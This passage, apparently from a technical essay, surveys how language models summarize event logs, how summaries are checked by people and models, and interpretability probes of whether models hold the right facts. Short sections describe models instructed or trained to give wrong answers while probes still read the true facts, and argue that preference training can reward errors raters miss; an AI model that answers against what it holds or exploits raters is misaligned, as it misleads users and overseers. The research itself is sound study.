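Other researchers have given models more structure than a list. *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a study of biased framing in news, used a prompt that described which events were the same, which came first, which caused others and which were part of a larger event. *StrucSum* (2025) had GPT-4o mini select sentences from scientific papers. The model's scores on automatic measures of faithfulness rose when the prompt also showed how each sentence was connected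 to others.

| Method | What the model reads | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| one pass | the source, once | missed events and wrong links |
| merged chunks | the source, once, then the chunk summaries | early errors that later stages can't correct |
| event table first | the source, once or several times, then the table | events missing from the table are missing from the summary |

For a one-page report, making an event table may take longer than writing the summary. A table is more useful for a log that covers several weeks, where a reader can't keep all the events in mind.

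### Filling in the table

A careless table can be worse than none. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a similar structure, a graph of the relationships between characters, to check summaries. GPT-4o mini went through a story scene by scene, grouped the different names for each character, and extracted relationships several times. The researchers kept the relationships that recurred. The model then judged whether each claim in a summary was correct, using the most similar scene and the three most relevant relationships.

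The table shows how closely the resulting scores followed human judgments of the same summaries. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores ranked the summaries exactly as people did.

| What the checker received | Novels (FABLES) | Short stories (STORYSUMM) |
|---|---|---|
| a scene and the carefully built graph | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| a scene only | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| a scene and a graph extracted in one step | 0.19 | 0.21 |

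The graph helped only when the model built it in small steps and repeated the work. An event table probably needs the same care, although this experiment tested a graph of relationships, not events, and used it for checking rather than writing.

Keeping only what recurs works for lasting relationships, such as a friendship that appears in many scenes. It is risky for events, because the decisive act may appear in the source only once, as Amara's change does. It is safer to have the model extract events from each passage several times and to check by hand any row that appears in only some attempts.

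The passage in each row should be an exact copy, so that ordinary software can confirm that it occurs in the source. This check is worth automating because models make copying errors. Hossain and Karmaker examined 300 errors that Gemma 4 31B made when extracting clauses from pairs of texts. In 22.7% of them, the model had found relevant content but copied the wrong stretch of text, changed the level of detail or altered the wording. Ou and Lapata asked models to cite the passages behind each sentence, but the models had difficulty citing accurately, and this was the least effective of the three ways of selecting passages that they tried. A text search can show that a quotation occurs in the source, but a person or a model still has to decide whether it supports the row.

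Times need similar attention. Before summarizing, Lyu and colleagues used software to convert expressions such as "yesterday" into full dates. The same step could identify which Tuesday an entry in a long log refers to.

The cause column should contain only causes that the source gives, along with who established them. Lyu and colleagues don't ask for a cause in their five questions. Instead, they tell the model in a later step to infer how events in different reports influenced one another. In their example, the model uses this step to expand "Saleh arrives in the United States" to "Saleh arrives in the United States for medical treatment." This is an improvement if one of the reports gives the reason, but in the server incident, the same instruction could lead the model to connect Ben's restart with the failure.

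### Writing from the table

Evidence is mixed on whether the writer, a person or a model, should work from the table alone or from the table and the full source. In the causal-graph experiment by Yamin and colleagues, the graph no longer helped with reversed narratives when the model also had the narrative. But Walden and colleagues found that models could use the source to correct faulty records of who did what.

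A reasonable compromise is to write from the table, including its quoted passages, and keep the full source for checking. The model then has the original wording of each event but not the narration order, which can cause errors. But the summary can't include anything the table lacks, so someone has to look for missing events before the writing starts.

Even with a correct table, a writer can assign an act to the wrong actor when joining two sentences. *InFi-Check* (2026) gives an example from a news story. In one sentence, the San Antonio Express-News first reported some charges, and in another, the district attorney, Christina Mitchell, did not return requests for comment. In the merged sentence, the newspaper did not return the requests. A writer can reduce this risk by naming the actor of each act instead of using "who", "he" or "they".

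### Splitting the summary and checking each claim

A sentence may contain several claims, and a checker who judges it as a whole can overlook a false one. *Span-Level Hallucination Detection for LLM-Generated Answers* (2025) describes a method that splits sentences by role. In a sentence stating that Petra van Staveren won a silver medal at the 2008 Summer Olympics, the software separates the verb "won", who won, what she won, and when. A checker can then compare each part with the source.

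A checker should mark each claim in the summary as supported, contradicted or unsupported. One of the prompts in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) has a model break a summary into factual statements, decide whether the source text contradicts or fails to support each one, and describe exactly what is wrong. A person can check that description faster than a bare verdict.

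Checking claims one at a time can miss errors about the order and causes of events, so the list of claims should include the order of the main events and any cause that a reader is likely to infer, even if no sentence states it.

The checker also has to find the right part of the source. For each clause in one text, Hossain and Karmaker searched the other text for the most similar sentences. The most similar sentence was the correct match for 63% of the clauses that agreed with the other text, but only 37% of those that conflicted with it. The correct match was among the five most similar sentences for 92% of the agreeing clauses and 80% of the conflicting ones. A checker given only one passage will often miss the one that contradicts the claim.

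Retrieving several passages still requires much less reading than going through the whole source again. To check 40 claims against a log of 100,000 tokens, a model would read 4 million tokens if it reread the full log for each claim, but 40,000 if it retrieved five passages of 200 tokens per claim. If the passages don't support a claim, the checker should consult the full source before rejecting it, since the search may have missed the evidence.

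A model can also use the results of the check to correct the summary. When Jeong and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the errors found in its film summaries, with explanations, the summaries' factuality scores rose by 12 to 14 points. But the same model wrote, checked and corrected the summaries, so any mistake it consistently overlooked would not have lowered the score.

### What human checkers miss

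People can agree that a summary is faithful and still miss errors that are obvious once someone points them out. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, had people check 96 summaries of 32 short stories from the website Reddit. The stories averaged less than 800 words, so nobody had to search a long text. The researchers compared three ways of checking:

- **Sentence by sentence:** three paid readers judged each sentence, and a summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
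- **Expert discussion:** three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a verdict.
- **Suggested errors:** GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three other paid readers decided whether each was real before judging the summary.

The readers who worked sentence by sentence agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance) and passed 63.5% of the summaries. After the researchers combined the errors that the three groups reported and removed the third group's false alarms, only 37.5% of the summaries counted as faithful, so the readers had often agreed with one another while missing errors.

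The study's percentages can be used to count what each method caught. The table also includes GPT-4 working alone, once on whole summaries and once on single claims, as in FABLES.

| Method | Faulty summaries caught, out of 60 | Sound summaries rejected, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| readers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| experts, with discussion | 43 | 0 |
| readers with suggested errors | 50 | 15 |
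| GPT-4, whole summary | 21 | 7 |
| GPT-4, claim by claim | 35 | 10 |

The zeros result from the method, because the final answer key included every error that the first readers or the experts had found. The experts also needed the discussion, since all three initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries.

In some of the hardest errors to catch, the summary attributed an action to the wrong person. In one story, a woman approaches a man, who turns her down, and his husband then calls her "Karen". In the summary, the man who turns her down also insults her. Of the three groups of readers, only the one with GPT-4's suggestions caught this. In another story, Jane throws tracking devices out of a car window, but in the summary she forces Margot to do it. Again, only one group noticed.

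Suggestions helped readers notice more errors, but also led them to mark some correct statements as errors. In one case, GPT-4 flagged a summary for calling a character the victim of a curse, because the curse was aimed at her father. The readers agreed, although the character suffers from the curse too. Subbiah and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods and reviewing the errors each one finds.

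The choice of readers also made a large difference. On a simpler version of the task, workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk passed 97% of the summaries, and workers from the freelancing site Upwork passed 64%. The three Upwork readers in the sentence-by-sentence test earned $100 each, or about $3 per summary for all three combined. That price would rise steeply for long sources.

Claim-by-claim checking was the best automatic method, with a balanced accuracy of 65%, compared with 58% when GPT-4 judged whole summaries. But it also wrongly rejected a few more summaries. Current models may do much better than GPT-4 did on either task.

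### Model checkers on long sources

*LongNovel* (2026) tests newer models on much longer texts. Its test set has 600 summaries of passages from Chinese and English novels, and half of the summaries are faulty. The passages are about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens long. Roughly half of the faulty summaries contain errors that the researchers had models insert, and the rest contain errors that models made while summarizing. Other models labeled the summaries written by models, and two people checked 204 of the 600.

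The benchmark has eight types of error. The examples here apply them to the server incident.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| entity | "Amara undid the change." |
| number | "Service returned at 10:50." |
| relationship | "Chen is Amara's manager." |
| reversed statement | "The review did not trace the failure to a firewall rule." |
| event | "Ben shut the server down at 09:10." |
| order | "Chen undid the change before the server failed." |
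| cause | "The server failed because Ben had restarted it." |
| invented event | "Ben apologized to customers." |

Each model read the passage and the summary and gave a score from 0 to 5, with 3 or higher counting as sound. The table shows the results for the two strongest single models.

| Length of passage | GPT-5.2-chat: balanced accuracy | GPT-5.2-chat: sound passed / faulty caught | DeepSeek-v4-flash: balanced accuracy | DeepSeek-v4-flash: sound passed / faulty caught |
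|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 0.785 | 80% / 77% | 0.785 | 84% / 73% |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.770 | 80% / 74% | 0.810 | 75% / 87% |
| 64,000 tokens | 0.810 | 82% / 80% | 0.830 | 82% / 84% |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.740 | 70% / 78% | 0.830 | 84% / 82% |

GPT-5.2-chat's drop from 0.785 on the shortest passages to 0.740 on the longest is weak evidence that length made the task harder. The score for the longest passages is based on only 100 summaries, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.82, and the model did best at 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-v4-flash improved on longer passages, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.755 to 0.670. None of these models was among the strongest available in late 2026.

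For accounts of events, the results for each type of error matter more than the figures in the table. GPT-5.2-chat identified 82.81% of the wrong numbers but only 36.25% of the errors in order. Errors in order and cause were generally the hardest for all the models to identify. This test was stricter than the one in the table because the model had to name the specific error, while in the table it could reject a faulty summary after finding any one of several. A checker may therefore reject a summary because of a wrong number but miss that events are reversed, leaving the user to find that error.

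The scoring rules are also lenient about causes. A summary with "simplified causality" can receive a 3, which counts as sound. The rules accept any cause that the passage supports, whether direct, indirect or root, and they ignore omissions. In the case where Amara's rule took effect only when Ben restarted the server, the summary "The server failed because Ben restarted it" would pass, since the restart was a direct cause. A balanced accuracy of 0.83 is therefore weak evidence of how well a model catches summaries that blame one person for a failure with several causes.

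Even the best model could confuse two events. In one novel, an emperor leads 40,000 troops against a rebellion, while another 70,000 go to a different war. DeepSeek gave full marks to a summary in which the 70,000 went to fight the rebellion.

The researchers also tried checking the summary in small pieces, each against a nearby part of the novel. They checked any piece that failed again, this time against the full text, and rejected the whole summary if even one piece failed both checks. This made little difference for GPT-5.2-chat, which scored 0.830 at 64,000 tokens and 0.750 at 100,000. It worked very badly for the older DeepSeek-v3, which at 100,000 tokens caught 92% of the faulty summaries but passed only 8% of the sound ones.

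Small mistakes accumulate when a summary is checked claim by claim. If a checker correctly accepts 95% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept all 20 claims in a sound summary only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). At 99% per claim, the figure is 82%. Checking by claim is still useful because it shows where an error may be, but a single rejected claim should prompt a second look rather than rejection of the whole summary.

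Two easier changes to the prompt had mixed effects. Putting the summary before the novel instead of after it lowered Claude's balanced accuracy at 64,000 tokens from 0.68 to 0.40, so it is normally better to put the source first. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's score at 100,000 tokens from 0.67 to 0.75 but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 0.67 to 0.61. A majority vote of three models was not significantly better than DeepSeek-v4-flash alone.

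### How many warnings are right

In *LongNovel*, half the summaries are faulty. If faults are rarer in practice, a larger share of a checker's warnings will be wrong, even if the checker is just as good.

Suppose a company has 1,000 summaries, 100 of them faulty, and a checker that is right 83% of the time on both faulty and sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 83 | 17 | 100 |
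| Sound | 153 | 747 | 900 |
| Total | 236 | 764 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 83 of the 100 faulty summaries. It also flags 153 of the 900 sound ones, or 17%. Only 83 of the 236 flags are right, or 35%. If half of the summaries had been faulty, as in the benchmark, 83% of the flags would have been right.

The checker is still useful, because a person who reads only the flagged summaries has 236 to check instead of 1,000. Of the summaries it passes, 2.2% are faulty, compared with 10% before checking. But an automatic system that rejected every flagged summary would discard nearly two sound ones for each faulty one.

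The result depends heavily on how often the checker rejects sound summaries. A checker with GPT-5.2-chat's rates on the longest novels would catch 78 of the 100 faulty summaries but also flag 270 sound ones, so only 22% of its flags would be right. To do this calculation for real reports, the company would first need to estimate how many are faulty, which it can do by checking a random sample by hand.

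### The server summary, checked

The faulty summary of the server incident reads, "After Ben restarted the payment server, it failed. Amara later restored service." Splitting it into claims gives four that are stated and one that is implied.

| Claim | What the source supports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ben restarted the payment server. | Ben restarted it at 09:10. | supported |
| The server failed. | It failed at 09:40. | supported |
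| The failure came after the restart. | 09:40 is after 09:10. | supported |
| The restart caused the failure (implied). | The review traced the failure to a firewall rule. | wrong cause; unsupported at best |
| Amara later restored service. | Chen undid the change, and service returned. | wrong actor; contradicted |

If the writer corrected only the wrong name, the summary would read: "After Ben restarted the payment server, it failed. Chen later restored service." Every claim would now have support, and the summary would probably pass under *LongNovel*'s rules, but it would still make Ben look responsible for the failure.

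Comparing the summary with the event table in the other direction reveals what is missing. The rows for Amara's change and the review's finding have no counterpart in the summary, and without them a reader can't learn why the server failed. Writing from the table instead gives:

> The payment server failed at 09:40 on Tuesday. A review traced the failure to a firewall rule that Amara had changed on Monday. Chen undid the change, and service returned at 10:05.

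Each act now has the right actor, and the summary attributes the finding about the cause to the review. It also keeps the source's "and" between Chen's act and the return of service. It leaves out only Ben's restart, which the rest of the account doesn't depend on. If the reader needs to know about every action on the server that morning, the writer can add, "Ben had restarted the server at 09:10, but the source does not connect the restart with the failure."

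## Testing whether the model held the right information

Checking the source can show that "Amara later restored service" is wrong, but not why the model wrote it, and the remedy depends on the reason. If the model never linked Chen to the repair, a clearer source might help. If it made the link but still wrote the wrong name, asking it directly who restored service might get the right one. If training favored stories with fewer people, only the developer can fix the cause.

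The table compares what the three explanations predict for further tests on the same source.

| Why the model wrote "Amara" | Probe for who restored service | Direct question, "Who restored service?" | Reworded request for a summary | Change in what training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it never linked Chen to the repair | finds nothing reliable | wrong answer or a guess | same kind of error | no clear prediction |
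| it made the link but didn't use it | finds Chen | may get "Chen" | may get "Chen" | no clear prediction |
| training favored a simpler story | may find Chen | may get "Chen" | error returns if the summary is still short and smooth | error becomes more or less common |

Like probes, the other tests have limits. A right answer to a direct question shows that the model can get the fact from the source when asked, but not that it had the fact available while summarizing. GPT-4o, for example, arranged events correctly in a causal graph but gave wrong answers about the same text. Rewording the source also tests something different from rewording the request, because a clearer sentence may let the model make a link that it couldn't make from the original.

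### How a model links a name to a fact

Suppose a text says that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist. A model that registered only the two names and the two jobs could not answer questions about who has which job, because the same four words would appear if the jobs were swapped. The model also needs a binding between each name and the right job.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built on a finding that the activations for a word in such a text are roughly the sum of two parts:

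activations for "Greg" = part for the word "Greg" + mark for the first person

activations for "nurse" = part for the word "nurse" + matching mark for the first person

The model marks both "Laura" and "physicist" as belonging to the second person. If researchers swap the marks on "Greg" and "Laura", the model answers as if Greg were the physicist.

To read these bindings, the team first trained simple probes to detect names, countries, jobs and foods. To find which directions in the activations carried the marks, they erased the difference between two people's marks, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then searched for changes that restored the right answers, and about 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough. The resulting "propositional probe" pairs each country, job or food with the name whose mark matches it best.

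The team trained the probe on template sentences and tested it on short stories that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written from the same kind of facts. Each story gave the country, job and favorite food of two people. The model being probed was Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2. The table shows how well the list of extracted facts matched the list of correct ones. The score is the number of facts on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

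| Text | Model's answers to questions | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| stories in English | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| the same, after the instruction "Always answer the opposite." | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| the same, after training to give wrong answers in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The researchers could still read the right facts from the model when its answers were wrong. But they had caused these errors on purpose, unlike a mix-up between Amara and Chen, and a model told to give the opposite answer may well need the right one to do so.

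A test of gender bias comes closer to a natural mistake. The texts stated the genders of two people, which sometimes went against the stereotypes for their jobs. The model's answers leaned toward the stereotype, and the bindings decoded by the probe did too, though much less. The bias seems to have affected both how the model bound the facts together and how it used those bindings, so the first two explanations can both be partly right about the same error.

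### Finding the right entry in a longer list

When the text had three people, Feng and colleagues' measure no longer clearly separated the second from the third. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists of up to 20 entries and found that models use three methods to retrieve a bound word.

They separated the methods by running a model on two texts and copying its internal state at the last token from the second run into the first. The first text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. After the copying, the model's answer about the first text depends on what the copied state contains:

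- **Position:** if it points to the second entry, the model answers "jam".
- **The name in the question:** if it points to Ann, the model answers "ale".
- **The answer itself:** if it points to the word "pie", the model answers "pie".

The model used all three methods. Position worked well for the first and last entries but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior in the middle of a 20-entry list. The position signal was blurred there, and many of the other answers came from entries near the one it pointed to. A formula that combined the three methods matched the model's next-word probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone. The same pattern appeared in nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

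If natural errors follow this pattern, a model that loses its place in a log will tend to take the name from a neighboring entry. The mistake is hard to spot because people in neighboring entries are often working on the same problem.

The researchers also put filler sentences between the entries. When the filler reached 10,000 tokens, one small model, Gemma 2 2B, had almost no position signal for the first half of the list, except for the first entry. The signal from the name in the question had also weakened. This could help explain why summaries are often less faithful to the middle of a long source, although the experiment tested answers to single questions, not summaries.

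### Who did what to whom

Word order alone doesn't show which of two people in an event acted. "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author was saved by the lawyer" describe the same rescue, while "The author saved the lawyer" describes a different one.

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations for 94 sets of sentences in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. In all four models, the activations for "The lawyer saved the author" were more similar to those for "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses the roles, than to those for "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning. Human raters judged the two sentences with the same meaning to be more alike.

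This shows that roles had less influence on the activations than grammar did, but roles could still have been present in a small part of them. The researchers therefore trained a classifier, which could use any combination of units, to tell whether two sentences had the same roles. They wrote sentences in 12 grammatical forms, such as "It was the man who gave the woman the milk", then trained the classifier on ten forms and tested it on the other two. Its accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy at the best layer, which was in GPT-2, ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which forms the researchers held back.

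The classifier did much better with attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the others. With the best head in BERT, it identified matching roles 79% of the time, and its accuracy hardly varied with the grammar. For comparison, about 70% of the human participants rated pairs with matching roles as more alike than pairs with reversed roles. The researchers could test the heads only in BERT because the method required a model in which words can draw on later words as well as earlier ones.

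BERT could evidently work out who did what, even though the information was hard to read from its hidden units. One reason may be that Denning and colleagues read the activations mainly at a single token that stands for the whole sentence, usually the final period. Feng and colleagues found the marks on the names and facts themselves. Denning and colleagues also tried averaging the activations over all the tokens, with similar results, but averaging can blur a mark that differs from word to word.

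The study provides little evidence about current chatbots. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the researchers excluded models with preference training because they wanted to know what a model learns from word prediction alone.

### Two acts in one sentence

Newer models still have trouble with some simple sentences. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested pairs such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model had to complete a sentence about what one of them prepares or consumes. Each sentence has two people and two acts but only one object, so the model has to bind "food" to both Alice preparing it and Bob consuming it.

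Guessing between "food" and "drinks" gives a score of 50%. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B did barely better than that, and much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, were often wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right most consistently. A model could score 75% without understanding the sentences, by storing one of the two bindings and guessing the other.

Most models were almost perfect when each act was given its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." They also did much better when the original sentence was reworded as "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store each act on the name of the person who did it. The models could therefore handle the words and the question, but were less reliable at forming or retrieving the bindings from the original sentence. The researchers didn't probe for those bindings,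 so it's unclear from this experiment which step failed.

A related experiment on Qwen3-32B shows why a successful probe can mislead. The model read descriptions of eight characters, and the researchers probed the period at the end of each sentence. They found two separate sets of directions, or "slots": a "current-entity" slot for the traits of the character that the text is describing, and a "prior-entity" slot for those of the character before. If the text says that Alice is tall and then that Bob is cool, a probe can read "tall" at the end of the sentence about Bob. Traits of characters further back were harder to read, except those of the first character.

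To find out whether the model used the two slots, Bogdan and Lindsey changed the slots' contents and checked how the answers changed. Changing the prior-entity slot affected answers to "Who came after Alice?" and to a question about whether neighboring characters had opposite traits. It had almost no effect on whether the model reported that someone in the list was tall, or on which character it named as tall. For those questions, the model relied on the words about Alice herself.

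The model's copy of Alice's height at the words about Bob serves other purposes, so a researcher who found it by probing those words might wrongly conclude that the model had the fact and ignored it. To show that a model held a fact but didn't use it, a researcher also has to test whether changing the information changes the answer.

### When a probe is right and the model is wrong

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, ran both kinds of test on errors that models made without any deliberate interference. Their experiment had four steps:

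1. The model read eight pairs, each linking a noun to an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The researchers drew new pairs for every trial, so stored knowledge was no help.
2. They recorded the activations at the last token of the question and trained a probe on 200 trials to name the right action.
3. They used another 200 trials to choose which layer of the model to read.
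4. They tested the probe on 200 further trials and looked at those in which the model's own answer was wrong.

When the models answered wrongly, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average, 19.6 percentage points more often than picking one of the eight actions at random, which would be right 12.5% of the time (95% confidence interval for the difference, 10.1 to 29.6 points). The researchers tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, but the average excludes two that made too few mistakes to measure.

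The probe's 32% accuracy on the models' errors includes some lucky guesses. If the probe is always right when a model holds the right answer and otherwise guesses among the eight actions, the share *h* of errors in which the models held the right answer satisfies *h* + (1 − *h*) / 8 = 0.321, so *h* is about 22%. The same calculation gives about 60% for OPT-1.3B. For Pythia-410M, the smallest model, the probe did worse than guessing. These figures are rough, because a better probe might find the right answer in more of the errors.

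The probe could have scored above chance by picking up something simpler than a binding, such as the most recent action word. To rule this out, the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. The probe's answer changed with the noun in 15 of the 16 models, and its accuracy averaged 37.1 percentage points above the 12.5% baseline.

They then tried to correct the errors by steering, which means adding numbers to a model's activations to change its output. When the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the activations away from the pattern typical of the model's answer and toward the pattern typical of the probe's. They didn't use the correct answer to choose the direction. This test used six pairs and 256 tokens of distracting text, so its results aren't directly comparable with those above.

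| Model | Accuracy before steering | Accuracy after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% |

Steering raised accuracy in all eight models where it was tried, by an average of 16.8 points. A push of the same size in a random direction corrected only 2% to 18% of the errors, so the direction mattered. Steering also introduced errors when the probe was wrong, and in one model it changed 36% of the correct answers to incorrect ones.

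Ravulapalli and colleagues also tested a simpler correction that didn't change the activations at the time of the answer. They inserted the pair decoded by the probe into the prompt, just before the question, and accuracy rose by 20.5 points on average across six models. Inserting a pair with a wrong action lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. These results fit the advice to keep the relevant passage in each row of an event table, but also show how easily a wrong row could mislead a model.

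### What a wrong top choice leaves open

Two of the same researchers, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), point out in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* that a model gives a score to every possible answer, and that its top choice shows only which score was highest. The results above therefore don't establish that the right answer gets lost between the model's internal state and its output.

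Suppose a model always gives "Amara" a score of 0, and gives "Chen" a score of −1 when Chen made the repair and −2 when Amara did. It will always write "Amara", because that name always scores higher. Whenever Chen made the repair, the model will be wrong, and a probe of its internal state could identify Chen correctly every time. But the scores also retain this information, since the score for "Chen" shows who made the repair.

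In general, let *Z* be the right answer, *R* the model's final internal state, *S* its scores for all the candidates, and *Ẑ* its top choice. Write *H*(*Z* | *R*) for the uncertainty about *Z* that remains once *R* is known. The model computes *S* from *R* and picks *Ẑ* from *S*, and neither step can add information about *Z*, so:

*H*(*Z* | *R*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *S*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *Ẑ*)

The information lost between the internal state and the scores is *H*(*Z* | *S*) − *H*(*Z* | *R*). Comparing a probe with the model's top choice doesn't measure this loss, because the top choice leaves out most of what the scores contain.

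Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one classifier on the final internal state of Pythia-1.4B and another on its scores, and compared them on 193 wrong answers. The classifier that used the internal state was right 14.0% of the time, and the one that used the scores was right 18.1% of the time. A more sensitive measure that accounts for the classifiers' confidence also showed no clear difference. The researchers therefore found no evidence that information about the answer was missing from the scores but present in the internal state.

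But the test was weak. With six pairs in the prompt, a random choice among the six actions would be right 16.7% of the time, so neither classifier recovered much information. They had only about 20 training examples for each action, and the researchers worded the test prompts differently from the training prompts. In other tests of Pythia-1.4B, probes were right on far more of its errors, 64% with eight pairs in the first study and 95% with six pairs in a separate reimplementation. The share of errors in which a model "held" the answer evidently depends heavily on where and how researchers look for it.

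The right action had the second-highest score in 43 of the 193 errors, or 22%.

### What changed with further training

The follow-up also compared versions of the same model from different stages of training, which bears on the third explanation. OLMo-2-7B made 194 errors in 400 trials after pre-training and 58 after training on example answers. Preference training reduced the count to 49, and a final stage that rewarded answers software could verify reduced it to 48. Probe accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% after training on example answers and then leveled off. On this task, preference training did not cause the errors and removed few of them.

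Another model, a version of Olmo 3 7B, fell from 59% to 51% accuracy with ten pairs over 2,400 steps of training that rewarded it for writing correct code. The researchers retrained probes at each stage, and the probes' accuracy showed no clear trend in one analysis but fell from 86.4% to 79.2% in another. Training for one goal can thus make a model worse at reporting simple facts, though it may remove less of the information than the wrong answers suggest.

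These comparisons use published versions of two models, so they can't isolate the effect of any one reward. The task also has no short, smooth story that a model could favor. Testing whether preference training makes summaries leave people out would require experiments on summaries.

With the code-trained model, a probe that the researchers trained only once, at the start, fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, a larger drop than for the retrained probes. A developer who wants to use a probe as a permanent check would therefore need to test it again after every update to the model.

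### Facts that change

The pairs in these lists never change, but events change the state of things. For example, Amara altered the firewall rule and Chen put it back. A model given an account of both changes has to track the state of the rule at each point.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied this with texts about seven boxes. A text lists what is in each box, then gives instructions to add, remove or move objects, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers found no sign that CodeLlama 13B updated a picture of all seven boxes after each instruction, as a person might. At the last word of the text, probes for where each mentioned object was were less than 30% accurate (guessing would give about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence were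 nearly 90% accurate (guessing would give 50%). The model apparently gathered the facts about a box only when it had to complete a sentence about that box.

The model also handled removal crudely. When an instruction removed an object from one box, the model marked the object itself as removed, with little regard to the box. This works as long as there is only one such object and it never comes back. The researchers predicted three situations in which it would fail, and tested them. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out of its answer.

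| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and an instruction removes "the hat" from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each have a pill, and an instruction removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes the peach from Box 1, and another puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the removal mark from the activations brought the missing object back in 59% to 74% of these failures in the first two situations, which supports the explanation. If an incident log records that Chen deleted a rule from a test server while a rule with the same name stayed on the payment server, a model that works this way could report that both rules are gone.

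Probes have trouble with changing facts too. On the same kind of task, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes could read an object's first location 54% to 87% of the time, but its final location only 0% to 29% of the time. In their earlier study, when a later instruction replaced a pair, a probe's accuracy on the cases the model got wrong fell to around the level of guessing. When facts change, the model may often not hold the right answer, or may hold it in a form these probes can't read.

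The box results also affect how to interpret a model's answer to a direct question. If a model gathers facts only when the text requires them, the question "Who restored service?" may itself cause the model to find Chen. A request for a summary mentions neither Chen nor the repair. The model's own words can have the same effect as a question, since "Service was restored by" needs a name to complete it. But nothing would prompt the model to gather facts about Monday's firewall change unless it had already begun to write about it. This could be one source of omissions, although Tang and colleagues did not test summaries.

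### From lists to long narratives

The list experiments show that a model can fail to form a binding, fail to update it, or form it and still give the wrong answer. They are much weaker evidence of how often each failure happens in summaries.

A narrative log is harder than these lists because the model first has to link the different mentions of a person, while the lists state each fact once, next to the right name. The lists also come with a question that identifies the fact required. A summarizer has to decide what to include, so these experiments, which mainly concern swapped actors, can't explain why omissions are so common.

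In other ways, a narrative is easier than the lists. It usually mentions an important person many times, and its events make sense together, whereas the lists pair words at random. Stronger models also make fewer of these mistakes. Qwen2.5-14B was right on 97.9% of the eight-pair trials, and the best models of late 2025 could parse the sentences about Alice and Bob. A leading model of late 2026 could probably bind three people to their acts in a four-sentence report without trouble. Binding errors are more plausible in a three-week log with dozens of people and many changes to the same machines, but none of these studies probed a leading model on a text like that.

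Step-by-step reasoning may also prevent some of the errors, because a model can restate "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" as two sentences before it answers. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest this but didn't test it. An event table has the same advantage because it puts each act in its own row.

Someone who uses a commercial model can't read its activations, but can run the other tests. For the server incident, the user could give the model the source in a new conversation, so that the faulty summary doesn't influence the answer, and ask who undid the firewall change. If the model answers "Chen", it can find the fact when asked, and having it answer such questions before it writes the summary may prevent the error. If it answers "Amara", the user could rewrite the source with one actor and one act in each sentence and ask again. A correct answer would then suggest that the original wording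 was the obstacle.

Each test needs several runs because the software picks each word partly at random. A model that gives the right name, "Chen", a probability of 80% and "Amara" 20% will still write the wrong name in about one summary in five. A single right answer to the direct question would then be weak evidence of why one summary was wrong.

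## Testing whether training favours a simpler story

A probe can show that a model held the right name, but not whether training led it to write a different one. To test that, researchers compare one model before and after preference training, or change what the training rewards. The argument for blaming training has four steps:

1. People who rate a summary know it better than they know the source, because the summary is much shorter.
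2. They reward a summary that reads well, including one with errors that they didn't notice.
3. An unnoticed error costs the model nothing, so training doesn't remove it and may even make it more common.
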